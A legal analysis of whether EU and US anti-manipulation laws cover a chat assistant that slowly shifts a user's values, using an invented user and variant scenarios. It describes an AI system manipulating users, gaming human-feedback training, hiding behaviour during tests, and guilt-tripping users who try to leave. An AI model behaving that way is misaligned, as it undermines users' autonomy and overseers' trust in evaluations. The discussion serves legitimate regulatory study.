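# Legal bans on manipulative AI and whether they cover conversation that changes a user's values

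## The question and the laws involved

The main laws that forbid companies to manipulate people in the European Union and the United States are Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the rule on deceptive interfaces in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and general consumer-protection law in both places. Months of daily conversation with a chat assistant may gradually change what a person thinks makes their own life go well. None of these laws mentions such "value-shifting conversation" by name, and whether any of them covers it depends on how each one defines words such as "technique", "decision" and "harm".

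### The Ana case

Ana, an invented user, is 34. Every night for eight months she talks to an assistant that remembers their past conversations. At the start she wants to return to nursing school and make peace with her sister. The assistant never tells her to give up either aim, but it praises an easy life and dwells on the drawbacks of ambition. When she brings up the application forms, it talks about night shifts and debt. When she brings up her sister, it talks about how calm the last few weeks have been. Nothing it says is false. By the end Ana has dropped both aims, and she rates her life 8 out of 10, up from 6 at the start. She has paid €20 a month, €160 in all.

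A lawyer who took the case would struggle to say what went wrong. No single conversation stands out, the sum of money is small, and Ana got the service she paid for and reports that she is better off. A cautious friend could have had the same influence over the same eight months without breaking any law. But Ana lost two long-held aims that she might well have kept without the assistant. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it by adjusting their wants to what is available or easy, and they disagree about how much satisfying such a preference is worth.

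Small changes to the facts could matter a great deal in law. Five variants each change one thing.

| Variant | What changes |
|---|---|
| Drift variant | Nobody intended the shift. It is a side effect of training the assistant on user approval. |
| Retention variant | The company tuned the assistant to keep subscribers. |
| Hidden-aim variant | The assistant says it is neutral, but someone has instructed it to steer Ana. |
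| Vulnerable-user variant | Ana is an isolated adult with depression. |
| Minor variant | Ana is 15. |

In the drift variant, nobody intends to change the user's values. Developers train assistants partly by rewarding the answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that this training can produce agreeable, human-like responses even if nobody decided to make the product feel like a friend. The AI Act's ban on manipulation can still apply to unintended effects, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. However, the ban also contains the phrase "purposefully manipulative", which a defence lawyer could use to argue that intent is required.

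In the retention variant, the company has a commercial motive, and the nightly talks are linked to a monthly payment. This brings the case closer to consumer law, which deals with how businesses influence what people buy and keep paying for. The link may still be weak, because the assistant need never mention the subscription.

Only the hidden-aim variant contains a lie, which is a false statement about the assistant's purpose. A regulator can quote that statement, and every law in the comparison has some rule against deception, so this variant is probably the easiest to bring to court.

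The last two variants keep the assistant's conduct the same and change the user. The AI Act separately bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Depression may count as a disability, but loneliness is not listed. Age is listed, which helps if Ana is 15, and the Future of Privacy Forum adds that risks that may be acceptable for adults are often unacceptable for children. The KIDS Act, a proposed EU law on protecting minors online, would also cover her at that age.

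### Legal vocabulary

The EU legislates mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act, binds companies and people directly in every member state. *AI Act its Relation to Children's Rights in Digital Environments*, a legal report from the German children's charity Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk, points out that the Act therefore needs no national legislation to take effect. A directive sets a result that each of the 27 member states must reach by passing its own law. A company that does something a directive forbids is in practice breaking a national law, such as France's or Poland's, and the details and fines can differ between countries.

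An EU law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose. The articles that follow contain the duties. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Recital 29 of the AI Act, for example, explains that the ban on manipulation can cover people who notice a technique but still cannot resist it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes guidelines to explain how it interprets a provision. Its guidelines on Article 5 contain many worked examples, which the law firm CMS summarizes for businesses in *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority over how the law is interpreted. Because the ban is new, much of the debate about its scope is about the guidelines.

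The Commission also drafts new laws, but these are not binding until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopt them, often after heavy amendment. An adopted law may enter into force on one date and apply from another. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the bans in Article 5 applied only from 2 February 2025 and the fines for breaking them only from 2 August 2025. According to CMS, the fines came later because there were no authorities to check compliance until then. The bans apply in principle to all AI systems regardless of release date, including an assistant released in 2023.

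Three words describe the companies involved:

- A provider, in the AI Act, is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market.
- A deployer, also in the AI Act, is whoever uses an AI system in a professional capacity.
- A trader, in consumer law, is anyone who deals with consumers in the course of business.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing for business readers, calls deployers "users", but Ana is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act, because she uses the assistant privately. If a clinic gave her the assistant as part of her care, the clinic would be the deployer. The firm that built the assistant and charges her €20 a month is both a provider and a trader, so two sets of rules apply to it. Where the firm is based makes little difference, since the AI Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital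 AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

### The laws in December 2026

The table lists the five EU instruments and the general consumer-protection rule of US federal law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The two AI Act bans are on separate rows.

| Law | Status | Whom it binds | Central test | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force; applies since 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
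| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Same | Same | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same distortion and harm | Same |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force; applies since 17 February 2024 | Online platforms, except micro and small firms | An interface that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise impairs their free and informed decisions | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
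| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) | In force, through national laws | Traders | An unfair practice likely to change an average consumer's transactional decision | Set nationally; in coordinated cross-border cases the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal of 11 November 2026 | Traders | For interfaces: likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour | 6% of worldwide annual turnover for fines by the Commission; national fines as under the UCPD |
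| KIDS Act | Proposal of 17 September 2026 | For chatbots: providers of companions and general chatbots accessible to minors | Design that simulates relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" | Press reports give 6%; the ceiling for chatbots is less clear |
| FTC Act, section 5 (US) | In force | Most businesses; banks and some others fall outside | Unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce | Normally no fine for a first breach; more than $50,000 per violation for breaking an FTC order or certain rules |

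Material distortion means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The AI Act's threshold is significant harm, which may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. A transactional decision is a consumer's decision about buying, paying for or keeping a product, or using rights over it. Dark patterns are designs that deceive or manipulate users of an online interface, or impair their free and informed choice. Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that the user finds hard to give up.

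The EU's ban on manipulative AI still applies after the AI Act was amended in the summer of 2026. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which the Act permits under strict conditions, and Orrick gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment also adds two prohibitions to Article 5, applicable from 2 December 2026, which bring the list from eight to ten. Judging by the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, they concern apps that make fake nude images of people and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither is relevant to Ana. The amendment did not change points (a) and (b) of Article 5 or the dates they apply from.

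The two proposals are at an early stage. The Digital Fairness Act grew out of a 2024 review of EU consumer law. The review found the existing directives still relevant but only partly successful, with deceptive and addictive interface design among the problems, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* briefing. The Commission's proposal would repeal the UCPD and re-enact its substance as a regulation, with a new chapter on digital practices. If it passes, it will replace the UCPD's row in the table, so traders will not face both. The main reason for switching to a regulation is that the Commission can itself enforce only provisions that apply directly, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). At present, the Commission coordinates large consumer cases but cannot enforce the rules, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online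 consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, and the new rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, in practice 2028 or later.

The KIDS Act, short for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* page. It might also benefit adults. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the Act's design duties would apply by default unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. If nobody had checked Ana's age, the provider might have to treat her as a possible child.

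Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, reports that the proposed act carries fines of up to 6%, the same percentage as in the DSA. But Galissaire notes that the proposal places social media under the DSA's supervision system and chatbots under the AI Act's, so the 6% ceiling may not apply to chatbot companies.

The percentages in the table also apply to different sums. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €500 million from the countries where the infringement took place, the maximum fine is €700 million under the AI Act and €600 million under the DSA. For coordinated cross-border cases, the UCPD requires countries to set a maximum of at least 4% of the €500 million, which is €20 million. In the United States, the FTC would normally begin with an order to stop, and large penalties would follow only if the company disobeyed.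 Ana would not receive any of the money from these fines.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), another EU law, applies to any assistant that remembers its users. It requires companies to process personal data fairly, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that European data-protection authorities count dark patterns as a breach of that duty. They are concerned here with decisions people make about their data, which are quite different from a decision about nursing school.

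A law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris worked with the European consumer organisation BEUC on its paper *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). The clinic tried out the companion apps Replika and Character AI and Snapchat's My AI, and reviewed the AI Act, the GDPR and the UCPD. It found the laws promising but of limited practical use against designs that cause dependency and overreliance. It attributed the limited use of Article 5 of the AI Act to uncertainty about which practices count as manipulative or deceptive.

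## What counts as a manipulative or deceptive technique

The manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies only when a case meets several conditions together. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list four:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
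3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Commission does not number this link as a separate condition, but the Future of Privacy Forum counts it as the fifth.

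Ana's assistant meets condition 1 because a company sells it to her. Conditions 3 and 4 depend on whether giving up an aim is a distorted decision and whether a contented user has suffered harm. Condition 2 concerns how the assistant influences her, and any one of the three kinds of technique is enough to meet it.

The Commission published the guidelines as an approved draft on 4 February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a notice on an Italian legal website. They have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The definitions and examples of the three techniques date from the February text. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes in *Guidelines for the application of the requirements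 of the Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission's guidelines do not cover the two prohibitions the EU added in 2026.

### The three kinds of technique

The Act does not define any of the three terms, so most of the detail comes from the guidelines.

**Subliminal techniques** work beyond a person's conscious awareness. The usual examples are images flashed too quickly to notice and spoken messages masked by louder sounds. The Commission also imagines a chatbot that flashes brief visual cues and plays inaudible signals to push people into harmful purchases. Ana's assistant uses none of these techniques, and she reads every word it writes.

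However, the Commission's definition is broader than most of its examples. A subliminal technique must be able to influence people who remain unaware of the influence, "how it works, or its effects" on their decisions or "value- and opinion-formation". That comes close to describing value-shifting conversation. Ana knows what the assistant said last night but not how eight months of such talk have changed her aims. The Commission's examples also include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. An assistant that responds to every mention of nursing school by talking about night shifts and debt arguably does this.

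A court would probably not treat a technique as subliminal just because the person is unaware of its long-term effects. The Act's phrase "beyond a person's consciousness" most naturally means something the person cannot perceive, and the broader reading would also make much advertising and schooling subliminal. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the reference to values highly subjective and expects it to cause difficulties in practice.

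The science behind the term is also weak. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, reviewed the psychological research on subliminal influence. In the best-known experiment, from 1957, a cinema flashed "Eat popcorn" on the screen during films, and popcorn sales reportedly rose by 57.7%. Researchers have often challenged that result. Attempts to repeat some later experiments, in which reading certain words was supposed to change how people behaved, failed. Zhong and colleagues found no concrete evidence that AI had yet manipulated anyone in this way, and reported that some researchers wanted to remove the term from the Act.

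**Purposefully manipulative techniques** "are designed or objectively aim to influence, alter, or control" someone's behaviour in ways that undermine their autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances. The Commission's examples include a system that plays background sound to make users anxious and one that uses personal data to write highly persuasive messages for each individual. The example closest to Ana's case is a well-being chatbot meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle. It exploits some users' weaknesses and leads them into dangerous habits, such as exercising to excess without rest or water. The ban covers the chatbot even if its provider did not intend this harm.

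Zhong and colleagues are more specific about how such techniques could work, listing five mental shortcuts that an AI system could exploit. One is the availability heuristic, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes to mind easily. People overestimate deaths from plane crashes, for example, because crashes are often in the news. Ana's assistant may work in a similar way. It brings up night shifts whenever she mentions the application forms, which makes the drawbacks of nursing easier to recall than her reasons for wanting to be a nurse. This is probably the most convincing way to describe the assistant's conduct as a manipulative technique, although the same description fits many worried parents.

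**Deceptive techniques** present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam, and a system that detects when it is being tested and stops its undesired behaviour until the test is over. A chatbot that merely makes factual mistakes, or "hallucinates", may escape the ban, especially if the provider has warned users about its limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and education.

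In the basic Ana case, the assistant says nothing false. A lawyer could still argue that a one-sided selection of true facts is misleading, and according to the guidelines, the Court of Justice has accepted a similar argument in consumer law. Zhong and colleagues, however, distinguish deception, which gives people wrong information to reason with, from manipulation, which interferes with the reasoning itself. Ana has accurate information about nursing, so manipulation is the better label for what happens to her.

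Telling users that they are talking to an AI does not solve the problem. The Commission treats such notices as a way to reduce the risk of deception, but accepts that they may not always be enough. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites evidence that the labels can even increase users' trust in a system. Ana has always known that she is talking to a machine, but she does not know which way its answers tend to push her.

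### Does anyone have to intend the manipulation?

The Commission's 2021 draft, which Zhong and colleagues quote alongside Parliament's amendments, did not include the word "purposefully". It banned only subliminal techniques, and only if someone used them "in order to" distort a person's behaviour. The harm had to be physical or psychological. The drift variant would have fallen outside this ban on two grounds, since the assistant uses no subliminal technique and nobody is trying to distort the user's behaviour.

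In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the ban. The same amendment replaced "in order to" with wording that covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. It also added a test of whether the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and it required the harm to be significant. The final Act kept these changes with small edits. It changed "likely" harm to "reasonably likely" harm and moved an exception for approved therapies from the article to recital 29, where it now refers to lawful medical treatment.

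The final text does not require anyone to intend the distortion, because an effect is enough. Recital 29 explains that the harm need not be intended either. The text is unclear on whether somebody must intend to use a manipulative technique, but the word "purposefully" suggests so.

The European Commission takes the view that an AI system can itself deploy a manipulative technique, without a human doing so. It reasons that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that deploy certain techniques or show manipulative behaviour. The Act's definition of an AI system supports this reading, because it includes systems with implicit objectives that nobody programmed. The Commission gives the example of a model that learns manipulation from training data containing a lot of it. In its second example, a model learns to "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it on people's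 approval, as in the drift variant. If manipulating the raters earns better ratings, training can reinforce the manipulation.

Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, but only if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission does not explain what makes behaviour incidental, and much of the argument about the drift variant depends on how that word is defined.

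A defence lawyer could argue from the Act's wording that unintended manipulation is not always enough to breach the ban. Parliament added "purposefully" and "effect" in a single amendment, so it presumably wanted both to mean something, and "purposefully" would add very little if intent never mattered. Some other language versions, which have the same legal force as the English one, give the Commission's position even less support. The German text uses *absichtlich* (intentionally) and the French *délibérément* (deliberately), words that normally describe a person's state of mind.

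It is also unclear whether "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques, since in English it could qualify both adjectives. The Commission treats deception as a separate category, for which a deceptive effect can be enough without any intent to deceive. It says, for instance, that a system may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance on a task.

The Commission's interpretation fits the aim of the ban, which is to protect people's autonomy, better than it fits the word "purposefully". There is little enforcement practice to guide interpretation, as no authority had announced any action under Article 5 a year after the bans took effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

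### General-purpose chatbots and the narrow reading

The Commission states that the prohibitions apply to general-purpose systems as well as to those with one intended purpose, and gives a general-purpose chatbot as an example. Providers must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. Before release, they should take "effective and verifiable" measures to prevent such behaviour where it is reasonably foreseeable. Examples include safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, user controls and clear information about how the system works.

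The measures these duties require must be feasible and proportionate, and a provider does not have to foresee changes in users that come from other events in their lives. Deployers also have duties, including not to bypass the provider's safeguards. For an assistant like Ana's, reasonable measures might include testing how it behaves over months of conversation, since a check of individual replies would find nothing wrong. A provider could also let users record their aims and ask the assistant to support them.

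However, the Commission also says that authorities should interpret all the Article 5 prohibitions narrowly, because breaches interfere most with the freedoms of others and carry the Act's highest fines. This does not strictly contradict the safeguards, which concern who has to act, while the narrow reading concerns which conduct counts. But in practice the narrow reading helps providers wherever the wording is open to interpretation. It makes it harder to treat ordinary text as subliminal on the grounds that users did not notice its effects, or to apply "purposefully" to an accident of training. The Commission interprets "purposefully" fairly broadly, so a provider could quote one part of the guidelines against another.

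Krook doubts that the Act will apply to this kind of case. He accepts that it covers harm that builds up over time, but thinks it unlikely to prevent the harms of prolonged, manipulative discussions with chatbots, which can work through "*seemingly* insignificant conversations". He also finds that definitions of manipulation differ between medicine, politics and law, but all involve some form of deception or trickery. The well-known incidents he describes are much cruder than Ana's case. In one, Bing's chatbot declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and encouraged him to divorce his wife. Ana's assistant never tells her to do anything, and a regulator would find no comparable sentence in its messages.

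### Manipulation and lawful persuasion

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion, which the European Commission distinguishes from manipulation mainly by its openness. Manipulation usually involves covert techniques that lead people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influence. It often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. A system that persuades lawfully may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it explains its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people judge that information for themselves.

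Whether a technique is manipulative also depends on consent. In the Commission's view, a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely choose it. An app that secretly reads customers' emotions so that it can offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy is manipulative. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and a company's practices are less likely to count as manipulative if it complies with data-protection and consumer law.

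Ana's case is hard to place on either side. The assistant gives her accurate information, and she can argue with it. But the assistant does not tell her that its answers lean towards an easy life, and it does little to help her weigh the reasons for going back to nursing school. She agreed to talk to an assistant, but that does not mean she agreed to let it influence her aims. In the drift variant, the company could not have disclosed an objective to discourage her, because it had no such objective.

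Philosophers have tried to draw the same line, and three of their accounts are relevant here. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making in a way the person could not easily discover. On a second account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Cass Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) defends a milder version, in which an influence is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Robert Noggle, starting with *Manipulative Actions* (1996), argues that manipulators try to induce a faulty mental state: a false belief, a desire the person has no good reason to have, or an emotion that does not suit the situation.

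The three accounts disagree about an open guilt trip. Suppose Ana says she is logging off early to fill in her application, and the assistant replies that she always leaves and that it will be lonely without her. Ana sees that the assistant is trying to make her feel guilty, but she feels guilty anyway and stays. On the first account this is not manipulation, because nothing was hidden. On the second it probably is, because she stayed out of guilt rather than because of an argument, although one could reply that a companion's loneliness is a reason to stay. For Noggle it is manipulation if the guilt is misplaced, as it would be if the assistant cannot feel lonely.

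*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) identifies six tactics that companion apps use when people try to say goodbye, and finds that these tactics can keep people talking longer than they intended. Overtly negative or coercive messages are more likely to provoke a backlash, while subtler ones, such as hints that the user will miss something, may prolong the conversation without users noticing the manipulation. The study compares these tactics with the AI Act's "subliminal" techniques, but users can read the messages, so "purposefully manipulative" seems a better fit. Recital 29 also covers people who notice a technique but cannot resist it, so the Act departs here from the account of manipulation as hidden influence.

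The accounts divide differently on the basic Ana case. Her assistant gives her true and relevant reasons, so it is hard to say that it bypasses her reason. But Moti Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) argues that a manipulator can work by giving people good reasons. The slant of eight months of conversation is hidden from Ana, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require the influence to be intentional, which excludes the drift variant. Noggle's account would cover the result if Ana now gives the drawbacks more weight than they deserve. But Noggle judges manipulation by what the influencer thinks is the right belief, desire or feeling. A friend who sincerely thinks nursing would make Ana miserable does not manipulate her by saying so, even if the friend is wrong. It is not obvious what, if anything, the assistant takes to be right.

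### The hidden-aim, retention and drift variants

The hidden-aim variant meets the technique condition most clearly. The assistant's false claim to be neutral is a deceptive technique. The instruction to steer Ana probably also makes the influence purposefully manipulative, because a person designed it. If a business customer of the provider wrote the instruction, that customer is the deployer and is responsible for using the system this way. The provider may also be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions. If the assistant never mentioned its aim and didn't claim to be neutral, there would be no false statement, but the secret instruction would still be strong evidence of manipulation, because the Commission describes persuasion as open about its objectives.

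In the retention variant, the company's purpose is to keep Ana as a subscriber, and the loss of her aims is a side effect. The company can argue that making a product engaging is ordinary business. The guidelines give this argument some support with the example of a companion app whose human-like design makes users more engaged. The ban does not cover that app as long as it does not use other manipulative practices in ways likely to cause serious harm.

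A regulator would therefore need to show how the tuning worked. If the company rewarded the model for longer conversations, and the model learned that users with fewer plans talk more, then discouraging Ana's plans served the company's goal. Krook considers the risk of manipulation especially high when a chatbot is run for profit and the user wants emotional support. The tuning would probably meet the technique condition if the company kept it despite knowing about this pattern. The case would be much weaker if the company had only made the assistant warmer and quicker to reply.

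The ban may or may not cover the drift variant. The best argument that it does is that the Commission describes almost exactly this situation, in which a system learns manipulative techniques through human feedback, whatever its provider intends. Ana's assistant also discouraged her consistently for eight months, which is hard to call incidental. And a provider that trains on approval can foresee that its assistant will favour comforting answers over useful ones, so it should have tested for this and tried to reduce it.

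The best argument against applying the ban to Ana's case is that being agreeable is not a technique. Her assistant learned to give answers that people like, and nobody, including the assistant, was trying to change what she wanted. Her aims faded as a side effect. Calling this "purposefully manipulative" would strip "purposefully" of most of its meaning, and authorities are supposed to read the ban narrowly. The guidelines that favour Ana also do not bind the Court of Justice.

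Whether the change in Ana's values was incidental depends largely on what the training rewarded. If people gave high ratings to kind answers, and those answers happened to weaken Ana's ambitions, the change in her values did not itself raise the ratings, and "incidental" seems a fair description. But if people with modest aims were easier to please and gave higher ratings, and training reinforced answers that made users' aims more modest, then changing users' values was a way of getting higher ratings, which is the kind of gaming the Commission describes. Ana could not tell from her own conversations which of these had happened. The company's training records would therefore matter a great deal, as would any signs of the problem that its staff had seen and ignored.

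## Whether a changed belief is a distorted decision

Even if the assistant used a manipulative technique on Ana, its provider broke Article 5(1)(a) only if the technique had the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This condition refers to behaviour and informed decisions, but not values, beliefs or opinions, which are what changed in Ana's case.

### The condition phrase by phrase

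**Objective or effect.** The objective can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. The European Commission distinguishes it from the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider offers it for, because companies rarely advertise manipulation. Someone has the objective of changing Ana's behaviour in the hidden-aim variant, but nobody does in the drift variant, so there a regulator would have to rely on the effect. The technique only has to be likely to produce that effect, judging by scientific knowledge and any information about how the system influences people in real life.

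For material distortion, the Commission requires a substantial impact on behaviour, not just a minor influence. Its guidelines are worded slightly more broadly than the Act, which refers to people taking a decision. The guidelines also refer to people behaving in a way they otherwise would not have, which could include habits that nobody consciously decided on.

The guidelines draw on consumer law, in particular the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, to interpret this phrase. Under that directive, an authority only has to prove that a practice was likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. It does not have to prove that the practice changed anyone's decision. The Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases may impair even this consumer's decisions. Under the AI Act, authorities would normally consider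 an average member of the group that the system affects, but if the manipulation is highly personalised, they may consider its effect on a specific individual. Ana's assistant remembers what she tells it, so a regulator could reasonably consider its effect on Ana herself. This could matter if most users would ignore remarks about night shifts but she did not.

The directive protects consumers' decisions about products, whereas Article 5 of the AI Act protects any person's behaviour, in commercial settings and elsewhere. The Act can therefore cover a decision like Ana's about nursing school, even though she buys nothing.

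The Commission describes appreciable impairment as a substantially reduced ability to make "informed and autonomous decisions", although the word "autonomous" does not appear in this part of the Act. It also states that the impairment can involve distorted decision-making "including in relation to opinion- and belief-formation". This is probably the passage in the guidelines that helps Ana most, because the Commission accepts that interfering with how people form beliefs can damage their ability to decide, though it does not say that a changed belief is itself a decision.

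The Act's ban applies only if the person takes a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken". The Act links that decision to the technique, so the natural comparison is between Ana's assistant and an equally friendly one whose answers do not favour an easy life. Comparing her with someone who has no assistant would also count the effects of ordinary company and advice. Some people who plan to return to nursing school never apply, whatever software they use, so it would be hard to be certain what Ana would have done. The guidelines require only a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, which is easier to show.

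### What "informed" means when values change

According to the European Commission, a person making an informed decision must know the available options and the risks and benefits of each. They must also understand how the AI system could affect their behaviour and, where appropriate, other relevant context. Ana knows a fair amount about nursing and could list reasons for and against it, but she does not know that the assistant's answers favour one side or that her aims have shifted in the same direction.

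In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) commented on the version of the ban that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. They proposed that a decision should count as informed only if the person has full comprehension, has accurate and sufficient information, understands how far an AI system may be influencing the decision, and is not subject to subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The last requirement would make the ban's condition about informed decisions almost redundant, because any decision influenced by a manipulative technique would be uninformed by definition.

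Even a full understanding of the facts does not settle the question when someone's values have changed. If Ana believed that nurses earn half of what they actually earn, a regulator could ask whether she would have decided differently without that error. But Ana has no facts wrong. She knows that nursing involves night shifts and that she once badly wanted to be a nurse, and she now gives the night shifts more weight. Another person with the same information could reasonably reach the same conclusion without being manipulated.

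*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the ban will miss outputs that are accurate but still misleading. It describes the ban as covering only intentional and subliminal manipulation. That description is too narrow, because the Commission reads the ban as also covering unintended effects and other kinds of technique. The criticism about accurate outputs is stronger for changes in values, since a person's values can change without the person coming to believe anything false.

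Another approach is to ask whether the person accepts how the change came about. Franklin had suggested something similar with other co-authors in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which discusses people's preferences about how their own preferences change. It argues that people have strong reason to prefer influences that are not manipulative, are meant to serve their best interests and help them towards their goals. Ana might not mind if a former nurse talked her out of the profession, but she might mind a great deal if her aims had faded because a model got better ratings for comforting answers. This approach fits the Commission's word "autonomous" quite well.

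But the answer may depend on when someone asks her. At the start of the eight months Ana would probably have objected to losing her aims this way, but by the end she may be glad of it. A regulator who trusted only her earlier answer would treat her old values as her real ones, although people sometimes outgrow their ambitions.

Researchers who study chatbot conversations make similar judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out rules for deciding when an AI has distorted a user's actions. If the user weighs the AI's input against their own judgement and chooses deliberately, the action does not count as distorted, even if it turns out badly. If the user follows the AI's suggestions and it is unclear whether their autonomy was compromised, the answer is "unknown". These rules are sensible for a single conversation. Ana did weigh each point against her own judgement, but the assistant was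 changing that judgement over the eight months.

### If a changed belief is never enough

On the strictest reading of the condition, the ban concerns only what people do. The words "behaviour" and "decision" support this reading, since neither normally refers to a belief. The Commission also distinguishes belief from behaviour when it says that deepfake labels reduce harmful effects on "opinion- and belief-formation and behaviour".

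Franklin and colleagues understood Parliament's text this way and wanted to change it. They argued that preferences and behaviour influence each other, so a system that learns what users like also changes what they like. Such a system might distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later. They therefore proposed banning systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences. The final Act kept the word "behaviour".

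Legislators had another opportunity to extend the manipulation ban to beliefs in 2026, when they added new prohibitions to Article 5, but they left the word "behaviour" in place. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces a new prohibition on fake intimate images of people who have not consented, which shows that a ban does not have to depend on distorted behaviour. Keeping "behaviour" in the manipulation ban is only weak evidence of what legislators wanted, because they may never have discussed extending it to beliefs.

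Applied strictly, this reading favours the company in every variant of the Ana case. Ana has stopped wanting two things, but she has signed nothing, quarrelled with nobody and carried on with her life. Even in the hidden-aim variant, where someone set out to change her aims and the assistant lied about it, a regulator would have to find behaviour that the lie distorted. This result is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that the ban protects individual autonomy. The reading's advantage is that no authority would have to judge what a citizen believes or why.

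### If a changed belief counts once it leads to a life decision

A less strict reading treats a change in values as one way a technique can distort a decision. The assistant changes what Ana wants, which then determines what she does. The Act does not require a technique to work on a decision directly or quickly. This reading still requires a decision, and it gives the Commission's mention of belief-formation a purpose.

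A court could interpret the ban broadly or narrowly. The law firm memo *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, by Paul, Weiss, emphasises the passages in the Commission's guidelines that call for a broad interpretation and warn against circumvention. A company could circumvent the ban fairly easily if it only had to change users' values first and let them act on those values later. In its defence, a company could quote the guidelines' aim of a proportionate interpretation that promotes innovation and legal certainty, but giving up a career plan is a decision even on a narrow interpretation.

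It may still be hard to identify the decision. Suppose the nursing school's deadline was 1 March, and in February Ana opened the application form, talked it over with the assistant and let the date pass. A regulator could treat this as a decision with a date and look for the conversations that led up to it. Ana's relationship with her sister is harder to treat this way, because she never decided to give up on it. She went on not calling, and after a while it stopped bothering her. The Commission's phrase about behaving in a way one otherwise would not have might cover this, but the Act's wording fits it poorly, even though losing her sister may matter more to Ana than losing a career.

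A regulator might also be able to act before the deadline. The effects do not need to have occurred, so evidence that the assistant was likely to make users like Ana abandon their plans could be enough. This partly answers Franklin and colleagues' worry about delayed effects. The ban would still not apply if the assistant convinced Ana that an easy life is best but she was likely to apply to nursing school anyway.

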